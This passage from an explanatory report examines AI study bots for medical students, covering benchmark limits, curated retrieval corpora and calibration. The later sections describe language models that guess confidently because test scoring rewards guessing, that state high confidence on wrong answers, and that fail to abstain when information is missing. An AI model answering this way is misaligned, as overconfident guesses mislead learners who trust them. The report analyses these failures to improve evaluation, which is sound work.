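On the multiple-choice questions, the worst model got 311 of 319 right and the best got 318. These scores were too close to the maximum to predict how the models would rank on either of the two open tasks. The open tasks also ranked the models differently, with OpenEvidence first on the laboratory reports and seventh on the written scenarios.

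The low scores exaggerate the models' weakness somewhat. A model loses points for any checklist item it omits, and the two models that the researchers asked to vary their length scored higher with longer replies. The three tasks also differ in format and in how much information they supply, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop. But a checklist detects omissions, which multiple choice cannot.

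Omissions also cause much of the danger. NOHARM, a test from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, scores how much an AI's advice could harm patients. It uses 100 real consultations between doctors and specialists, plus 1,000 altered versions of them, according to AMBOSS, a company that sells study and reference material to students and doctors. Lazarus reports that 76.6% of the harmful errors, across every system tested, were omissions. The systems included OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and all three names also appear in the near-perfect MedQA results. A bot that chooses the right antibiotic from a list of five may still answer a student's open question without mentioning the allergy that rules out that drug.

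Exam-style testing remains popular partly because software can mark thousands of answers in minutes. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine and found that 1,704 used exam-style tasks, while only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

### Whether a right answer comes with a right explanation

Students learn more from an explanation than from the letter of the correct option, and OpenEvidence advertised its 2025 system as one that teaches the reasoning behind each answer. The system's score of 100% doesn't measure how well it explains that reasoning, because the marking counts only the option chosen.

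The answer to the paracetamol question in the first section is N-acetylcysteine. A bot could choose it but wrongly explain that the drug binds paracetamol in the stomach. N-acetylcysteine restores glutathione, which the liver uses to neutralise a toxic breakdown product of paracetamol. The bot would get full marks, but the student would learn the wrong mechanism, and Step 1 might well test the correct one. The exam would also not mark the bot's reasons for rejecting gastric lavage and the other options, although a student who chose lavage needs those reasons most.

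OpenEvidence published an explanation for every question in its 2025 test, so teachers can check them. Independent evidence on the tool's explanations is more limited. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that the tool returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. That is far better than plain chatbots, which can invent references. The study did not test whether the references supported the claims, and the citation studies described earlier give reason for caution on that point.

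Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can get a case right without being able to justify it. On the laboratory reports, the models averaged 0.366 for correctly applying a rule from the evidence but only 0.165 for stating the rule and naming a source for it, and all ten models showed this gap. Some of the gap may be stylistic, since a model might omit a source it could have named. Even then, a student reading the reply has no way to trace the conclusion.

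### Whether the raters resemble learners

Real queries and human raters avoid many of the problems of a multiple-choice score, but both comparison studies used qualified clinicians as raters, and Feng and colleagues matched each question to a specialist. That makes sense for a doctors' tool. A cardiologist will catch a wrong dose of a heart drug and can follow an answer that skips two steps without noticing the gap, but a second-year student can do neither.

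Physicians who judged which of two answers would be easier to verify barely agreed with each other beyond chance. The median comparison covered two answers and five ratings in 127 seconds, so few of them can have opened the sources. Someone who already knows the subject may find an answer easy to verify because it matches what they remember, but a learner has to follow the link and understand the page.

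The questions also partly differ. A student could have asked some of the queries in Feng's set, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass, but not others, such as what percentage of patients in a particular rectal cancer trial had a certain stage of disease.

OpenEvidence cautioned that the benchmarks behind Darwin's results test a model working alone, while in practice an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision. By the same reasoning, a study bot's answer is good if the student can later handle a similar case without the bot. Raters who already know the medicine cannot judge that by comparing two answers.

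## What a curated corpus gains and loses

A clinical search tool covers far more medicine than a student needs and leaves the choice of sources to software. A school can instead build the corpus from documents its teachers choose. That keeps out bad sources, such as an undated web page with an old gonorrhoea regimen, and lets the school match the corpus to the syllabus. A bot with a known corpus can also refuse questions that the documents don't cover.

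Collecting the right documents is not enough to make a search return material that matches the syllabus. In *CHSR-RRF*, Ateya, Ndum and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 74,018 passages for Cameroon's national school examinations from past papers, syllabuses, textbooks and similar material. When they tested 61 questions with an ordinary search, 76% of the passages returned belonged to the wrong subject, level or examination. A younger pupil might get an A-Level physics passage on relativistic momentum, which is on topic but too advanced to be useful.

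The researchers fixed most of this by labelling each passage with its subject, level and paper, then removing those that didn't fit before searching the rest. This cut the out-of-scope share to 17%. Applying the same filter after the search was useless, because it discarded most of the results without replacing them. Even filtering before the search retrieved a passage matching every expected label for only three of the 61 questions.

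A medical school that puts five years of teaching into one corpus will have the same problem and could use the same labels. But with a strict filter, a first-year student who asks how a drug works would not see the contraindication that the school teaches two years later.

A chatbot also has to be designed to refuse well. The one in *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* covers five areas of prostate cancer education, but patients also asked it about other things, such as whether to give up whole milk. When the science was unsettled, it replied that it couldn't answer and suggested asking their healthcare provider, and when good information existed elsewhere, it directed them there. A study bot could similarly refer students to a textbook chapter or their lecturer.

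### A benchmark on one German guideline

Some of the strongest evidence for a curated corpus comes from *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026). The corpus was a single document, the March 2021 version of the 156-page German national guideline on oral cavity cancer. A panel of mostly specialists wrote 50 questions from the guideline, and two reviewers took the reference answers from its text.

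The first round compared six systems, and a custom version of ChatGPT with the guideline uploaded came first. It ran on a different model from the four plain chatbots, so it was unclear how much of its lead came from the guideline. In a more useful second experiment, five models answered every question with and without the guideline. The retrieval pipeline combined vector and keyword search, re-ranked the top 20 passages and kept the best five.

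Three surgeons rated the answers. The team had removed the citations to hide which answers used retrieval, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Because the blinding failed, the researchers gave more weight to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer made none of the tested models. The judge received only the question, the reference answer and the reply. It scored each reply's accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that invented specifics.

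| Model | Accuracy, without → with guideline | Answers with hallucinated content, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |
| All five | +0.64 on average | 42% → 4% |

The accuracy gains were large for the three weaker models. For DeepSeek and GPT-5 they were small enough to be chance. This fits the break-even formula above, although a model that already scores 4.18 out of 5 also has little room to improve. On 25 further questions from the same guideline, all five models improved, including GPT-5, which gained 0.64. The fall in hallucinated content didn't depend on the model's strength. For a student with a good chatbot, the main benefit of the guideline was probably fewer wrong details.

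The AI judge's scores were within one point of the surgeons' 95.7% of the time, but the surgeons knew which answers had used the guideline, so the judge may share their bias, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge. AI judges also tend to prefer long answers, but that can't explain this result, because retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264. Shorter answers have less room for false claims, but the fall in hallucinations held up after the team adjusted for length.

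The 42% figure is less certain than the fall itself. In the first round, the surgeons flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers, while the judge later flagged 36% of the same model's answers without the guideline. When the surgeons scored the second round, their overall rate was close to the judge's (16.5% against 18.2%). Either the surgeons became much stricter between rounds or the two rounds measured different things, and according to the paper, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

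Searching one guideline is also much easier than searching PubMed. The five passages included 92% of the guideline sections that the reference answers relied on, while the Yale search often found nothing useful.

### The Swedish examination result

Retrieval also appeared to help in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), which includes 535 multiple-choice questions from the Swedish clinical examination for doctors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 52.15% on its own, below the 60% pass mark, and 65.57% when it could retrieve from added medical texts.

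The researchers warn against overinterpreting this result. They made the benchmark, so they knew what type of questions it asks and could add text tailored to answering them. They say the experiment shows only that context "can be added to answer specific questions". It doesn't show that retrieval improves medical understanding or makes a model safe.

The comparison also calls for caution because the two scores seem to come from different sets of questions. The retrieval run covered 488 questions, and its score of 65.57% is 320 right answers. The baseline score of 52.15% matches 279 right answers out of the full set of 535, but no whole number out of 488. If the model had got all 47 missing questions wrong, its score with retrieval would be 59.8%, which is still nearly eight points above the baseline but just short of a pass.

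The baseline was also strangely low, which makes the gain look bigger. GPT-4o scored 83% on the same examination without retrieval, and Llama 3 70B, an older open model, scored 70%. The benchmark marks an answer wrong if its format is slightly off, which may have lowered Gemini's score.

### Why a matched corpus inflates the result

Suppose the corpus can answer a share m of the questions students ask. Retrieval adds g points of accuracy on those questions and costs l points on the rest, where the passages are only a distraction. The overall change is

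mg − (1 − m)l

Anyone who writes the test from the corpus, or picks the corpus to suit the test, sets m, the share of questions the corpus covers, to 1. If the gain on covered questions (g) is 13 points, roughly the Swedish gain, and the loss on uncovered questions (l) is 2 points, roughly the drop on general medical questions with the childbirth corpus in the Zanzibar app, the net gain is 13 points when m is 1, 7 points when m is 0.6 and 2.5 points when m is 0.3. A bot that refuses uncovered questions avoids the loss but leaves students without answers to them.

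Few studies test the same models at both ends of this range. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. In one condition, the models received a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer. In others, they received search results from Radiopaedia, a large radiology reference site. In this study, a high-risk error is a wrong choice that could plausibly harm a patient.

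| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Explanation written with the answer in mind | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% |

The tailored text added about 21 points, while the real search added 2.5. Wind and colleagues call the tailored version an upper bound that no one could deploy. The gain from a bot built from lecture slides should fall between the two.

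The German result has the same weakness, because the guideline was both the corpus and the source of the answer key. Seventeen of the 50 questions asked about the strength of a recommendation or the grade of its evidence. A model can identify the right treatment and still get wrong how firmly a German committee recommended it. The guideline was also five years old when the team ran the paired test, so an answer that reflected newer evidence could have been counted as a hallucination. Vollmer and colleagues concede that a model given a guideline will unsurprisingly do better on questions about it, and they base their argument on the pattern across models.

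A corpus that matches an examination only in subject matter helps much less. *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) evaluated models on a benchmark of 12,751 questions from Spanish professional examinations, giving them passages from 18 textbooks that students use to prepare for the USMLE. The books and questions overlapped closely in topic, but the team found that performance depended mainly on the model's size and reasoning ability, and that more complex methods, including retrieval, brought limited gains.

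In the worst case, the corpus contains the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal only a benchmark's name, pages that repeat a question without its answer, and pages that include both question and answer. Any tool that searches the open web could encounter all three with MedQA, which has been online for years. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) avoided the problem in its MedQA experiment by retrieving only from explanations written for a separate set of Indian examination questions, without the questions or their options.

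Tests can also understate the value of a corpus, because even a perfect one will appear to add nothing if the model already knows the answers. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends questions that a model mostly fails without documents and mostly answers correctly with the right documents. Standard licensing questions no longer qualify for a strong model. A school that wants a fair test could use the questions students typed into its study bot the previous year, including those its documents can't answer.

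### What students did with a course bot

NeuroBot TA, the neuroscience bot from the first section, is one of the few course bots with published usage data. Thomas Thesen, who teaches the second-year course at Dartmouth's medical school, built it with former student Soo Hwan Park. Its corpus includes textbooks, lecture slides and clinical guidelines. The figures here come from a Dartmouth news article, *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows*, and a conference abstract, *A Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Teaching Assistant for Personalized Self-Directed Learning* (Thesen, 2026).

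The bot had 360 conversations across two year groups with 190 students in total, or about two per student for the whole course. Each conversation was about eight messages long. Use rose sharply before examinations, and much of it came after hours, when no lecturer was available. Students mostly checked facts, clarified basic material and asked about course logistics, and seldom had long discussions with the bot.

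Of the 143 students who completed the final survey, nearly half thought the bot was a useful study aid. The university's article reports that students "overwhelmingly" trusted it more than general chatbots, but the figure it gives is that more than a quarter of respondents highlighted trust and reliability. That isn't an overwhelming share, though it could well understate students' trust if they were writing comments rather than ticking a box.

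Neither account includes a measure of accuracy. Dartmouth's article states that the bot answers only questions it can support with the vetted materials, but this describes its design. Readers can't tell how often the bot worked as designed or how often students came away with wrong facts.

Students complained most often that the bot couldn't answer questions beyond the course materials. Thesen describes this as a trade-off, since the limits that build trust also make the bot less useful. The abstract recommends telling students clearly where those limits lie, introducing the bot early in the curriculum, and adding logistics documents to the corpus. Adding those documents is an easy way to fill a gap that the builders could see in their own logs.

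The Bristol study of NotebookLM has much less data. Athavale and colleagues encouraged all 284 second-year students to use the tool for four months in 2025, then asked for their views. Thirteen showed interest in a focus group, and two turned up. Seven others filled in a survey. Only six of these nine students had used the tool to any real extent.

Four of the seven survey respondents rated NotebookLM somewhat or very reliable and three were neutral, though two of those three had barely used it. Five would recommend it to other medical students and two would not. Both interviewees liked being able to choose the sources. One thought this "in a sense" solved the problem of hallucinations, which is more than the evidence above supports. The researchers taught these students and had written the six protocols in the corpus, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their interpretation of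 the comments. They had no access to usage data, so they couldn't tell what the other 275 students did. The responses from these nine participants are useful as a source of ideas but provide almost no evidence about medical students in general.

### Gaps, old slides and copyright

Dartmouth's article raises the possibility that a course bot's narrow scope nudges students towards larger chatbots with less quality control, which seems very likely given how easily students can open ChatGPT. Refusing a question protects students only if they then turn to a textbook or a lecturer. A bot with an excellent corpus that refuses many questions could therefore leave students no better informed than a plain chatbot would, and its accuracy figures wouldn't show this.

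Better software won't close most of these gaps. Ateya and colleagues examined 36 questions from the five types that their Cameroonian system handled worst. The corpus lacked the material in 21 cases, the software prepared the files badly in 10, and the search method was at fault in 5. Scores on formula-heavy questions improved once the team fixed the file preparation, but questions that depended on mark schemes or tables still scored zero. A medical school should expect similar problems, particularly with the tables and diagrams that lecturers often use for drug doses and pathways.

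Someone also has to keep a curated corpus up to date. Outdated material like the ceftriaxone slide is the obvious danger, and a yearly review only partly removes it. CDC changed its ceftriaxone regimen in December 2020, so a school that updates its files each September would have taught the old one for another nine months.

*Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a main corpus, which the team updates by hand once a year, with a live search limited to 200 approved medical websites. When the two disagree, the system uses the live result. The live result will often be right, but approved websites also have old pages, and the newer page may come from another country's health authority.

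Their quality filter also favors older evidence. It admits research articles only if they come from higher-ranked journals and have at least 50 citations, and a trial that overturns standard advice needs time to collect that many. This may do little harm in licensing examinations, but it matters more on the wards.

Copyright also limits what a corpus can contain. Bristol told its students not to upload copyrighted material, such as lecture slides, without the owner's consent, but slides, textbook chapters and question-bank explanations are what a student revising for an examination would want to upload. Athavale and colleagues avoided the issue by writing the protocols themselves. Dartmouth lists textbooks among NeuroBot's sources, but a school that wants to include a commercial textbook or question bank will normally need the publisher's permission and may have to pay for it. The cheapest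 corpus would consist of staff notes, public guidelines and open-access articles, which would leave an American student without much of the material written specifically for the USMLE.

### Labelling sourced and unsourced answers

Thesen's team is exploring a compromise in which the bot would also answer questions beyond the course materials, but would mark answers that came from retrieval as highly reliable. Students would have less reason to switch to another chatbot, and they would at least know when an answer came from outside the vetted material.

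The word "reliable" is the weak point, because a label can show where an answer came from but can't guarantee that it is correct. Whether retrieved answers deserve more trust also varies by system. They plainly did in the German test but not in the Yale tests. A school would have to measure the difference on its own bot before using such a label, and again after changing the model or the corpus.

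A single reliability label for a whole answer is also too coarse. A "highly reliable" label on the earlier reply about aspirin in pregnancy would apply even to the starting week, which the reply's quotation didn't support. Labelling each claim separately would be better, but something other than the answering model should do it, since a model can attach a citation to a fact it took from its parameters.

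A more modest label than "highly reliable" would serve most of the same purpose. The bot could label each sourced claim with the lecture's name and last review date, and each unsourced claim with "not in your course materials". A student who sees "last reviewed 2019" next to a drug dose has a reason to look it up, whereas "highly reliable" invites misplaced trust. The labels might still have little effect on a tired student, and neither Dartmouth account reports a trial of them.

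## Why a bot gives wrong answers with confidence

The wording of an answer and its source label are both poor guides to whether it is right. A confident wrong answer is an incorrect answer with no sign of doubt to prompt the reader to check it. Language models produce such answers partly because of how companies train and test the models, and retrieval can make these answers more common.

### Three meanings of confidence

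"Confidence" can mean the tone of the text, the probability a model gives when asked for one, or how consistently it repeats an answer. Suppose a student asks a bot for CDC's dose of ceftriaxone for gonorrhoea, and it replies "250 mg" in a certain tone, without a "probably". When the student asks how sure it is, it replies 90%. But if the student asked the original question in ten new conversations, the bot might answer 250 mg six times and 500 mg four times. In ordinary use, the student sees only the tone.

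In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Each reply looked certain, and only repeating the question exposed the guessing. Repetition doesn't expose an error that a model makes every time, though. A bot that learned the old ceftriaxone dose from thousands of documents may well give it ten times out of ten.

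Companies sometimes let developers see the probability a model computed for each answer option. On medical questions, these probabilities tend to predict errors better than the confidence level written in the model's answer.

### Calibration, worked on 100 answers

Calibration is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated bot states 80% for each of 50 answers, about 40 of them are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and calculate

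ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

where N is the total number of answers, nᵢ is the number in group i, accᵢ is the share of that group that is right, and confᵢ is the group's average stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. The table works through 100 made-up answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
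| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.11, so the stated confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. Most of the calibration error comes from the top row, which also contains 12 of the 25 wrong answers.

Stated confidence can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If the bot had stated 75% for all 100 answers, its ECE would be 0, because 75 of them are right, but a student couldn't use the number to pick out the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

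### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes off w points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstention, which means declining to answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)w

Answering therefore beats abstaining only when

p > w / (1 + w)

| Points lost for a wrong answer (w) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
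|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, choosing a threshold t and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). (Their paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The scoring rules in the latest bulletin for the US licensing examination include no deduction for wrong answers (w = 0), which is why USMLE advises candidates to guess. Candidates typically need about 60% of the questions right to pass (USMLE, 2026).

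Guessing can decide an exam result. A candidate who is sure of 160 of the 280 questions on a Step 1 paper would score 57% without guessing. Blind guesses on the other 120, with five options each, would add about 24 right answers and raise the score to 66%. Nobody studies from the 96 wrong guesses. But a bot that handled a student's questions the same way would give about 184 right answers and 96 wrong ones, all in the same tone.

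Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". If two models have the same knowledge and one of them guesses whenever it is unsure, the one that guesses scores higher on every such test. A company that tunes its models to do well on these tests will tend to produce models that guess. MedQA scores also count only right answers, so abstaining can't raise a model's score there.

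The researchers trace the errors themselves to an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can't work out some facts, such as birthdays, because they follow no pattern. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays after this stage. The rare drug doses mentioned earlier may be similar. Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" to such questions, but the researchers argue that the tests discourage this.

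### How often today's models guess

Test scoring can't be the whole explanation, because leading models face the same tests but guess at very different rates. Some of the best evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It introduced a general test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, one of which is health.

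Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The firm reported these rates in October and November 2026.

| Model | Effort setting | Month | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
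| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, so a student's chances of getting a guess may also depend on the effort setting.

A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers 60% correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, the first gives about 12 wrong answers and the second about 4. The first also gives 20 more right answers, so a student who checks its answers might reasonably prefer it.

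Artificial Analysis's overall score penalises guessing, because wrong answers lower it and refusals don't. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds (w = 1), so a score of 0 means equal numbers of each. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. It gets 79% of the questions right and, by subtraction, about 12% wrong, so it answers wrongly on more than half of the questions it fails to get right. A model that often guesses can therefore still score well under a fairly strict rule if it also knows a lot.

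### How passages discourage abstention

A retriever always returns something, even when the corpus lacks the answer. The model then receives several passages about the right disease, which can lead it to answer a question it would otherwise have declined.

Joren and colleagues measured this in models from 2024, using about 1,450 general-knowledge questions from three sets. They recorded whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention, and an AI rater judged whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question.

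| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall in abstentions is intended, since passages that contain the answer should let models answer correctly instead of abstaining. Gemini declined every question, probably in reaction to the prompt, so its drop exaggerates the effect of the passages. GPT-4o's abstention rate hardly changed.

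When the retrieved passages were insufficient to answer a question, the models generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially when the question required several steps of reasoning. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. If so, medical study bots have a serious problem, because in the Yale evaluation the retriever found no relevant passage for 31% of the questions but still passed the model 16 passages each time.

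But insufficient passages don't always produce a wrong answer. The best models in Joren and colleagues' tests were right on 35% to 62% of these questions, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. *RAG-X* (2026), which diagnoses medical RAG systems, classes such answers as hallucinations, or lucky guesses. Its scheme sorts each reply by whether the retriever found the answer and whether the model relied on the passages:

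- In effective use, the retriever found the answer and the model used it.
- In information blindness, the retriever found the answer but the model didn't use it.
- In a lucky guess, the retriever missed the answer but the reply was right anyway.
- In a correct rejection, the retriever missed the answer and the model didn't rely on the irrelevant passages.

Calling a correct answer "lucky" because the search failed is inaccurate when a strong model learned the fact in training. The category is still useful, because an ordinary accuracy score counts these answers as successes and so hides how often the search failed.

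Ren, by contrast, argues for retrieval in describing the app for midwives in Zanzibar. Retrieval slightly lowered the app's scores, but Ren keeps it, partly because a model that sticks to a retrieved source is much less prone to confident fabrication than one that answers from its parameters alone. The German guideline test supports this, since retrieval sharply cut hallucinated content and the passages usually contained what the answer needed. The two sets of results fit together fairly well, because sufficient passages give a model facts to use instead of guesses, while insufficient ones can lead it to guess when it would otherwise have abstained.

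### Whether medical models can tell when they are wrong

Several studies prompt models to report how sure they are of their answers to medical questions. They test the models without retrieval, so they show only how a study bot's underlying model behaves.

In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, GPT-4o took a Polish specialty examination in vascular surgery and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. It got 88 of 120 questions right, but its ratings didn't reliably predict which ones. It got four of the first twelve questions wrong and rated its confidence 5 on all four. Its only rating below 5 in those twelve was for a correct answer.

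*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-examination set, asking for an answer and a confidence level. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In the table, a confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence of about 80% or more.

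| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Confident errors | Abstained after the change | Confident errors after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

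GPT-5 was well calibrated on the ordinary questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. Mistral was right half the time, but its stated confidence averaged nearly 99%, so it made almost all its errors with high confidence.

After the change, GPT-5 abstained less often than the 25% expected from picking at random among the four options. Its average stated confidence fell from 81% to 69%, which reflected the problem with the questions, but it still usually chose an answer. A student who saw only the answer would have missed this warning. Llama's internal probabilities also contained a warning. Its stated confidence averaged 97%, while the probability it computed for its chosen option averaged 28%, barely above chance for four options.

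The test is a little unfair, since a question can give plenty of information and still lack the right option. A model that picked the closest remaining answer may have been treating the task like an exam. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. For example, confident errors make up 82.8% of Llama's replies, but wrong answers overall make up only 79.8%.

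A stronger model did better on a similar test, MetaMedQA, which includes questions with no correct option and questions with no known answer. An earlier study using MetaMedQA had concluded that models lack the self-knowledge needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on the 1,373 MetaMedQA questions.

| Measure | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
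|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The small model's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while GPT-5.5's was fairly informative, so stronger models seem to be better at judging their own answers. GPT-5.5 still failed to recognise nearly a third of the missing answers and over two fifths of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high.

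Students often leave out a detail that decides the answer, such as a patient's allergy. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, simulated this by removing key facts from questions in MedQA and a private AMBOSS set, and adding an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstention was the right response in 77.6% of a sample of the altered questions. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases.

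Although 71.4% of the model's abstentions were appropriate, abstention was right for 77.6% of the sample, so a model that abstained at random would have done about as well. The 71.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of just 49 questions, in which the model abstained seven times and was right to do so five times. A sample that small can show that the model abstained too seldom, but it provides little evidence of how well the model chose when to abstain.

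When the researchers switched on the step-by-step "thinking" mode of the Qwen models, accuracy rose slightly, but the models abstained slightly less often. Most current chatbots reason before they answer, so they may also have become slightly less likely to abstain when they should.

### What reduces confident errors

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. In one version of their test, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added a note that the information might be insufficient and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain. They conclude that such notes had no meaningful effect, and average stated confidence barely changed. But confident errors fell from 18.0% to 13.0% of GPT-4o's answers and from 24.8% to 16.2% of GPT-4o-mini's. These are worthwhile reductions for such a small change to the prompt, although the other three models hardly changed. Kalai and colleagues suggest a more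 precise instruction that states the confidence threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer.

A bot can also abstain whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. In the example of 100 answers, a bot that answered only when it stated 95% confidence would make 12 errors instead of 25. But it would withhold 27 right answers, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise only from 75% to 80%. Thresholds work well only if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

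Conformal prediction is a more careful way to set the threshold. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of their questions to choose a threshold so that, on similar questions, the options above it should include the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the threshold is 0.2 and a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, two options remain, and a bot could show the student both instead of picking one. Larger sets of remaining options generally went with lower accuracy, so set size can be used as a sign of uncertainty. However, the method needs a list of options, and most questions to a study bot don't come with one.

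The most natural remedy for a RAG bot is to check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before answering. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 hand-labelled examples. A bot that refused every question with insufficient passages would also withhold right answers it could have given from training, so the researchers combined the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. This improved accuracy on the questions the models still answered by 2% to 10%. The gain depended heavily on the material. Gemma gained more than 10% on one question set at the strictest settings, but nothing on a harder set, where it got only 18.4% right overall.

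A school may still prefer the blunter rule, because students can't check even a right answer against their course materials if no passage supports it. Under either rule, the check for missing information also needs to be verified. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a system that first identifies what information a text lacks and then verifies that it is missing. The second step corrected up to 37% of the first step's errors, though the benefit varied between datasets.

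Training a model to abstain has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to abstain was asked about the vaccine vial monitor, a heat-sensitive label that shows whether a vaccine is still usable. It chose "I Don't Know" and explained that the question lacked context. The paper presents this as a success, but the question has a listed correct answer, and a student would have learned nothing from the reply. Attributing a gap in the model's knowledge to the question is better than inventing an answer, but it is still misleading.

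An answer can also show which step is uncertain and still be useful. A student who asks for the gonorrhoea dose without giving the patient's weight could get "500 mg for a patient under 150 kg; the slides don't cover heavier patients". None of these studies measured the effect of such answers, and they would be hard to score with a test that sorts every reply into right, wrong or abstained. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, since its AI judge counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or points out the problem with the question. A teacher would still have to check by hand whether the bot had marked the right step.

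## Whether students notice the errors

A student who spots a wrong answer and looks up the right one loses only a few minutes. The errors that matter are the ones students believe, and a bot's accuracy score doesn't show how many of those there are.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

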